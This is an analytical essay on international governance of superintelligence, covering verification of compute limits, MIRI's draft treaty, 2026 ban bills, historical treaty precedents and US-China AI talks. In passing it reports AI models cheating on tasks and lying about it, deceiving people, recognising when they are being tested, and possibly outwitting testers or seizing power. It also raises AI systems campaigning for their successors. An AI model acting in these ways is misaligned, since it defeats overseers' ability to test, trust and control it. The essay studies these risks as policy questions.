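Baker and colleagues group the verification methods into six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, devices that monitor data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and other signals, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a violation, there would be an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one would reveal it. But inspectors have to confirm both that declared work follows the rules and that there is no undeclared work. If they had a 95 per cent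 chance of noticing a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the agreement would be only as reliable as the lower figure.

Researchers have since begun testing verification methods on hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a test site with Nvidia H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both failures and successes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western authors, still found in November that the methods vary in maturity. The 2024 estimates assume that someone pays for the work, so they should not be read as a timetable.

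### A month at one data centre

Suppose an agreement bans unlicensed training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023. A company has a data centre with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, each capable of at most about 10^15 operations per second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the centre could do up to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 26 times the limit. To rule out a prohibited run during that period, inspectors would have to account for a little over 96 per cent of the chips' time.

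Inspectors would begin with the chips. If 5 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to have the same chance. They would also have to look for chips that the company hadn't declared, and use cameras between visits.

Inspectors would then examine what the chips did. The company's declaration might look like this:

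| Declared use | Chips | Main evidence | Most they could do in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers, in 60 separate pods | 7,680 | Inspection of cables and network equipment | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP per pod |
| Small, permitted training runs | 1,500 | Inspectors read the code or have parts of the work repeated | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Switched off | 600 | Power meters | 0 |
| No reliable record | 220 | None | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

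The pods are less of a concern because a single pod would have to run at full speed for three months to reach the limit. The small training runs need closer attention because those 1,500 chips together could do nearly four times the permitted amount. Inspectors would probably have to read the code until a trusted data centre exists to repeat the work.

The 220 unexplained chips could have done only 57 per cent of a prohibited run, so the centre passes. But a training run can last longer than a month. If the same number were unexplained the next month, the two months' total would exceed the limit, so inspectors would have to carry the unexplained hours forward. They would also have to add them to any unexplained hours at the company's other sites.

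At the end of the month, inspectors could be highly confident about the number of chips and the cabling and, if they had seen the code, fairly confident about the training runs. But they would have learned nothing about undeclared buildings, and they would not know whether the company's conduct was safe in other respects. For example, the company could have used the pods that month to run AI agents to research better training methods, which a limit on training runs does not forbid.

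### How far the comparison with nuclear inspection holds

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the agency that inspects chemical plants for weapons. Baker and colleagues also drew on precedent, using an IAEA framework as their starting point for working out what AI inspectors would have to confirm.

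Advanced AI chips are fairly similar to enriched uranium in that they are hard to make, only a few plants can produce them, and inspectors can count them. Lost chips are harder to find, because they give off no radiation and look much like other computer parts. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track each chip from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

The comparison is much weaker for training methods. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. The computing power needed for a dangerous model falls as researchers find better methods. Suppose it fell by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 today. If the agency lowered its limit to match, the data centre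 in the example could do 700 times the permitted computation in a month, and inspectors could leave only 14 of its 10,000 chips unexplained. Inspectors would need either much better inspection methods or much more access.

Unlike plutonium, a model can also be stolen without anything going missing, because the thief needs only a copy. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a chip registry gives little protection once a copy has leaked. Scher and Thiergart's best suggestion is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres. This is incompatible with publishing a model openly, as many Chinese developers do, so an agency would have to decide before release which models were too dangerous to publish.

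The agency would differ most from the IAEA in whom it inspects. The NPT lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons, and it requires inspections only of the others. A similar arrangement for AI would exempt the two countries with the leading developers from inspection. The agreements that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missiles are a closer precedent than the IAEA.

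The IAEA is also weaker than the body OpenAI proposed. It leaves reactor licensing to national regulators, and it can't punish a country that breaks the rules. It reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. An AI agency would therefore need penalties that members could impose without the council, such as stopping chip sales.

### Secrecy, capture and cost

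A government might refuse inspection because it fears espionage. An inspector who reads a developer's code could take home the methods that keep the developer ahead, and in a tense race these could be among the most sensitive information a government has. The agency could reduce the danger by choosing the least intrusive check that gives it the information it needs. Inspecting cables, power meters and chip counts reveals much less than reading code. Where inspectors must see code, they could live on site and have limited contact with their own country. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments to build AI data centres away from military bases, so that a visit to one doesn't expose the other. These precautions would leave some risk, which a country should compare with the risk of not knowing what its rival is building.

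Companies might capture the agency because most of the people who understand frontier models work for them. Banning staff from moving directly between the agency and the companies it inspects would help, but would also make recruitment harder. Mixed teams of inspectors from rival countries offer better protection, since a Chinese inspector has little reason to overlook an American company's violation.

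A powerful state could capture the agency too. Some proposed chips would work only while they had a valid licence, and an agency could enforce its rules by letting the licence expire. Whoever controlled the agency could then shut down another country's AI. When American models went offline in June, users elsewhere saw how much they depended on a single government's decision. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such enforcement. This rule would have to be built into the hardware as well as the treaty, perhaps with each party holding part of a key, because a promise not to shut down another country's chips is unlikely to hold in a crisis.

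Running an agency would cost little compared with building AI. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and an agency with ten times that budget would cost less than half a per cent of the $1 trillion training run that Forethought expects by the end of the decade. The larger burden would fall on developers, who would have slower links between chips, wait for licences, and use computing power to repeat old work. Baker and colleagues would limit this burden by covering only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Universities and small companies would then mostly escape inspection, but the agency might have to lower the threshold as training methods improved, which would bring in more of them.

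## A treaty against building superintelligence until conditions are met

A licensing agency needs a standard for deciding which developers may go ahead. Supporters of a ban think no usable standard exists, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe or how to test whether it is. They conclude that no developer knows how to keep a promise to build one safely, so the only adequate safety promise for now is not to build one.

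### The argument for a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, set out the most detailed version of this view in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently take power from humans, and would probably cause their extinction.
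2. Nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, and developers are unlikely to find out before they build one.
3. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so developers can't plan to stop just short of the danger.
4. A superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so it isn't enough for the careful developers to stop.
5. Governments could verify a worldwide halt today but may not be able to later.
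6. Governments should therefore agree on a worldwide halt now and keep it until the danger has passed.

The second premise is the most disputed. MIRI points out that developers haven't solved much easier problems, since users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie about it. These failures are good evidence that current methods are unreliable, but they don't show that better ones will come too late. MIRI itself expects catastrophe, but replies that governments needn't be sure of it, because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure many experts accept, would be a far greater risk than any other industry is allowed to impose on the public.

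On the fourth premise, MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

Someone could accept all this and still prefer licences, hoping that developers can make models more capable in small steps and check each one. But strict licensing could amount to a ban. Under the capability thresholds that OpenAI proposes, developers also couldn't build superintelligence if nobody could demonstrate sufficient safeguards for it.

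### The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. More than 70,000 people have signed it. The signatories named in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Another signatory, Stuart Russell, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

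The Statement does not specify what evidence would meet either condition. One measure of scientific opinion is a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, cited by MIRI, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A later survey in which nearly all respondents put the chance below 1 per cent would suggest a consensus. But many of these researchers work for companies that want to build superintelligence, so their confidence would need to rest on results that outsiders had replicated. Such results might include alignment methods correctly predicting the behaviour of several generations of models, and monitors catching models that testers had trained to deceive.

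All of that evidence would come from weaker models. A method that worked on ten generations could fail on the eleventh if it was the first able to outwit its testers. Scientists could therefore agree that the remaining risk was small, but not that it was zero, and someone would still have to decide what level of risk to accept.

Public support is easier to measure, although the results depend on the question asked. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support in September for a ban on superintelligence combined with a pause in advanced AI. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

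Campaigners can also read too much into a poll. In the Future of Life Institute's own survey, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, and 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want AI regulated without having a view about a race.

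All these polls are American, but everyone in the world would bear the risk. Strong public buy-in should therefore mean lasting majorities in most countries, preferably confirmed by their legislatures. Governments would also have to stop AI systems from campaigning for their successors.

### MIRI's fifteen articles

MIRI's *Summary* describes the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. Its articles cover the following:

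| Article | Main content |
|---|---|
| I | No member builds superintelligence or lets anyone in its territory build it |
| II | Definitions and numerical limits |
| III | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, and a technical body under it |
| IV | Limits on training |
| V | All but the smallest groups of AI chips go into registered, monitored sites |
| VI | Monitoring of chip factories, and a presumption against sales to non-members |
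| VII | Continuous checks on what the chips are doing |
| VIII | Limits on research into AI methods and chips |
| IX | National agencies to enforce the research limits, and interviews with researchers |
| X | Shared intelligence, asylum for whistleblowers, and up to 20 short-notice inspections per country a year |
| XI | Disputes, with five days to answer a complaint |
| XII | Sanctions, sabotage and military action against anyone trying to build superintelligence |
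| XIII | Tests of newly trained models, to see whether the limits need changing |
| XIV | Amendments, and a review every three years |
| XV | Withdrawal with 12 months' notice, after giving up or disabling large groups of chips |

Article II of the draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

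The Executive Council can act only if all its members agree, which is a serious weakness. China could veto an inspection of a suspected secret project on its territory, and the United States could do the same. MIRI based these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's version, a superpower whose request was vetoed would have to rely on its own intelligence services, then choose between sanctions, force and doing nothing. The treaty would be clearly better if neither superpower could veto an inspection of itself.

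### The compute thresholds in chips and days

A compute threshold limits how many FLOP a developer may use to train a model. MIRI's draft has three:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, further training of an existing model is illegal.
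- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal, apart from exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

The top limit is about a quarter of the computing power that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

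The draft also bars anyone from holding more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its maximum speed, in a low-precision number format, does about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them do about 1.6 × 10^16, so they would need about 63 million seconds, or two years, to do 10^24 operations. The table gives MIRI's figures for larger groups of chips and its estimate of how soon authorities could register them.

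| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each country would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 chips into declared sites and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. But the deadline conflicts with MIRI's own estimate that finding the smallest groups would take until the second year.

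The hardest case to detect is probably a hidden group of about 1,000 chips. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but it isn't sure they can find sites with 1,000, which could finish a prohibited training run in 12 days. It also estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

MIRI accepts that better training methods would weaken these limits, as they would a licensing agency's. It cites the same rate as in the earlier data centre example, with the computing needed for a given result falling by two-thirds a year. After three years, the 16 chips could match that two-year run in 27 days. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress. The technical body could lower the limits, but eventually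 they would cover home computers, which MIRI doesn't think anyone should monitor.

A newer problem is that AI systems now help find these better methods. When MIRI wrote the draft, it judged that existing models weren't clearly able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. It warned that if models could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. By late 2026, METR estimated that AI was roughly doubling the pace of research at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would therefore need rules on what AI agents may work on inside the monitored data centres, rules the draft mostly leaves for later.

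### The ban on research

Article VIII of MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training across scattered small sites, or improve AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited part of this research. Work on a specific use, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would remain legal.

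MIRI calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but expects the policy to do little damage outside AI. It compares the policy to American law on nuclear secrets, under which certain information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. But American courts have never settled whether that law violates the right to free speech. In 1979, the government dropped its best-known test case, against a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb.

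The damage to other sciences could be larger than MIRI expects. Weather forecasters and drug researchers use the same chips as AI companies, so a ban on more efficient chips would raise their costs too. Much alignment research could become illegal, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more capable. Officials would have to decide thousands of doubtful cases, and a cautious official would probably refuse many harmless projects.

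Still, enforcement looks possible for research that needs large teams. MIRI counts about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them regularly and pay them to work on something else, as Western governments did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. But MIRI admits that a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape notice.

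Critics also worry that governments would misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. MIRI replies that a superintelligence built on the present course could leave one to ten people in control of the world. This is a fair argument that the present course is more dangerous, but it doesn't address the risk to a Chinese researcher whose government uses monitoring interviews to look for dissidents.

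### Article XII and the risk of war

Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act to stop the attempt, even if the offender has not signed the treaty. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

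One objection is that this could start a war. A country outside the treaty has not promised to refrain from retaliating, and if China or the United States withdrew, the target would be a nuclear power. MIRI replies that a government might attack anyway if it believed its survival was at stake. It argues that written rules and inspections would give that government other options first, and that a rival that knew what to expect would be less likely to provoke an attack. MIRI cites precedents such as the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

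The reply is reasonable if governments have good evidence, but each government would judge its own evidence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that didn't exist. A government could easily make a similar mistake about a data centre, because one running a model for customers can look much like one training a forbidden model from the outside. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. The treaty could reduce the danger by requiring the technical body to confirm the evidence before anyone uses force, except when a prohibited training run is about to finish.

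### The 2023 draft treaty

Two years before MIRI's treaty, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, drafted a shorter one modelled partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same top limit as MIRI's treaty but differs on almost everything else.

| Subject | Miotti's draft | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision begins at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
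| Existing models above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal to own or use | Legal to use, with limits on further training |
| Research | No limits | Bans on the most dangerous work |
| Who sets the limits | A yearly conference in Geneva, later an international agency | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Violations | Reports to the UN Security Council | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
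| Benefits | Members must work out how to share them worldwide | No article on sharing |

Miotti's version would now be much harder to adopt. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and governments would have to take such models away from hundreds of millions of users. Without limits on research, the cap would also need to fall every year. But Miotti's draft comes closer to the common good principle, because it makes sharing the benefits a duty. A poor country that joined MIRI's treaty would be safer from extinction and could still buy AI services, but it would have no claim to a share of the gains.

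### How the ban would end, and what waiting would cost

MIRI's draft has no expiry date and no fixed test for lifting the ban. MIRI suggests conditions similar to the Statement's, along with controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Amendments need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the ban in place indefinitely, even after scientists agreed it was safe to proceed. A government that was behind in AI would have a good reason to do so.

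Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposals on the grounds that researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. That objection applies less to a ban that began now, because researchers could spend years studying models that already deceive people and recognise when they are being tested. Researchers might still reach a point where they could learn more only from a stronger model, so the treaty would need a procedure for training one under tight security.

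MIRI thinks a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but wants governments to prepare for one that lasts decades. Others argue that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. MIRI considers this an irresponsible gamble, because systems too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve alignment, and people would have to trust stronger ones before knowing how to make them trustworthy.

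If superintelligence would cure diseases or slow ageing, delaying it for decades could lead to many preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so on the very optimistic assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would lead to about 60 million deaths. If building it now carried a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll would be 800 million. Waiting until it was perfectly safe would then save lives overall only if the wait was shorter than about 13 years. If waiting only halved the risk, the limit would be less than seven years.

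These assumptions favour the critic, since no medicine could immediately prevent every death. People who also care about future generations will accept a much longer wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living. MIRI adds that medical AI could keep improving under its proposed exceptions, so a ban would rule out only the cures that need superintelligence. Even so, someone who thinks the risk is nearer 1 per cent and cares mainly about people alive today has good reason to oppose a ban that might last for decades.

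### The campaign and the bills of 2026

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026, Miotti (2026) argued, like MIRI, that governments can monitor a ban through the chip supply chain, but perhaps only for a few more years. Miotti proposed that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then build a group of countries to deter everyone else. Miotti compared this with nuclear non-proliferation, which critics also thought unrealistic. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, and even one such failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

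More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers had by then backed binding limits on superintelligence, according to Miotti. In September, over 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Burnham to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced an American bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and their companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The government would have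 to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is far too broad for a permanent ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's best models arguably do that already, so the new department might have to destroy products that millions of people use. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with warning signs such as the capacity to deceive humans, which current models have shown in tests. The bill's ban is permanent, whereas the Statement would let scientists and the public end the ban it proposes.

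Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass Congress. President Trump, who told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", would probably veto it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, preferred a more measured approach.

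MIRI admits that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign its treaty. It replies that policies often lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes them possible, and it proposes to start with easier steps:

1. The two governments promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, tell each other about their most dangerous systems every year, and give notice of large training runs.
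3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments on problems such as unemployment and misuse.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The first two steps would be useful even to governments that don't believe in the risk of extinction. But gradual negotiation conflicts with MIRI's warning that limits get harder to enforce every year. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks. If training methods kept improving at the rate MIRI cites for nine years, 16 chips could match today's forbidden two-year run in less than an hour.

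## Whether rival states would sign and comply

An agreement on superintelligence would achieve little without the United States and China, whose developers lead the field. The case that both would sign it and keep it has three premises:

1. No state gains from a superintelligence that nobody controls.
2. Political leaders can come to believe this.
3. Each state can check well enough that the other is complying.

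Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because a bomb gives its owner an advantage over enemies, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. The strongest objection is that governments race because they expect to keep control. Suppose a government values a reliable agreement at 50, sole control of a superintelligence at 100, and an uncontrolled one at −1,000. Even if it were sure to finish first, it should race only if it put its chance of keeping control above about 95 per cent. If it valued losing control at 0 instead, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

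Whether rival states would sign and comply depends a lot on whether their leaders believe a superintelligence can be controlled, and the clearest proof that it can't would come too late to act on. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" assumes that the winner stays in charge. Leaders sometimes change their minds. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to build up American arms, and in 1985 he declared jointly with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But Reagan and Gorbachev knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, and leaders today have no comparable example of what a superintelligence would do.

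Large data centres are hard to hide, which supports the third premise. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, according to Scher, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. Scher is less confident about finding small sites, and calls the checks on a research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. How good the checks need to be depends on what a state could gain by cheating. A single hidden project that reached superintelligence might upset the balance between rival states, whereas a few hidden warheads would not have upset the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union.

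### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

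The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which the Americans would destroy their bombs before the two sides discussed controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about who would have to take a risk first under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its research while the United States still had the world's only atomic bombs. China could similarly object that a freeze on AI would preserve an American lead. But nobody has a superintelligence to surrender, so the United States and China could stop on the same day.

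Guerreschi, who heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, thinks that campaigners could persuade Trump to lead a new version of the plan together with Xi Jinping. He thinks this depends mainly on Trump's consent, because Xi already calls for global governance. The events of 1946 suggest that this is too optimistic, since the Soviet Union also called for international control of the bomb, but the talks failed over inspection, the veto and the order of concessions.

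### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence that rivals can cooperate. In August 1967, during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty. President Kennedy had feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and then joined the treaty.

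Compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been uneven. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then wrote an additional protocol that gives its inspectors wider access, but countries can decline it. The treaty's five nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but together they still have more than 11,000 warheads.

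The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on this treaty comparatively easily because it mostly restrained other countries. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states long before they agreed to limit themselves. Such a deal would be worth having, but it would not stop the race between their own developers.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

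The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it began greatly expanding its weapons programme soon after signing. Tens of thousands of people worked on agents such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

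The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which it ran after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, is the most worrying precedent for an AI agreement that rests on promises. Banned research on better training methods looks much like permitted research, just as work on a weapon can look like work on a vaccine. A state might also cheat because it assumes that its rival is cheating, and some Soviet officials believed that the Americans had kept a secret programme. However, training a frontier model takes far more equipment and electricity than growing anthrax, so inspectors could count chips even if they could not police research done on paper.

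### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the four. It required countries to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money from a special fund. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join would lose trade. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls.

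The United States had little reason to cheat on the Montreal Protocol. The US government estimated at the time that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers. The country would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them. Industry also expected to sell substitutes for CFCs.

AI companies have no substitute to sell, and they have much more to lose than CFC producers did. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion value of the chip designer Nvidia in 2025. The true ratio is well below 400, because those figures compare annual sales with the value of a company's shares. Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger.

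Cheating was also unusually easy to spot. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The scientists could sample the air without anyone's permission, but air samples wouldn't reveal a secret training run. Negotiators could still copy the fund and the trade restrictions, since members of an AI agreement could offer access to chips and models on the same terms.

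### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both called them constructive (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel then lapsed when the US administration changed.

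During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Including the talks in trade negotiations gives them regular meetings and senior officials, but it could also let either country use them as leverage in a tariff dispute.

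Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", as the White House Accord does. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

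In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he hoped the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a "major" operation, and human involvement would be only nominal if an officer had ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

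Trump and Xi remained far apart on wider rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that the dispute over chips was still unresolved when the meeting ended.

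Everything the two governments have announced concerns talks, warnings or the military use of AI. Neither has promised to limit training runs or admit inspectors. Their leaders will meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each side wants

The American government believes that it is ahead and that its lead keeps the country safe. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using, and said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If that is right, the United States would give up more than China under a common limit. The Soviet biological programme also gives Washington a reason to distrust a promise it can't check. Talks can still serve American interests. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who said talks offer insight into Beijing's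 advances and vulnerabilities, which also gives Chinese officials a reason to be guarded.

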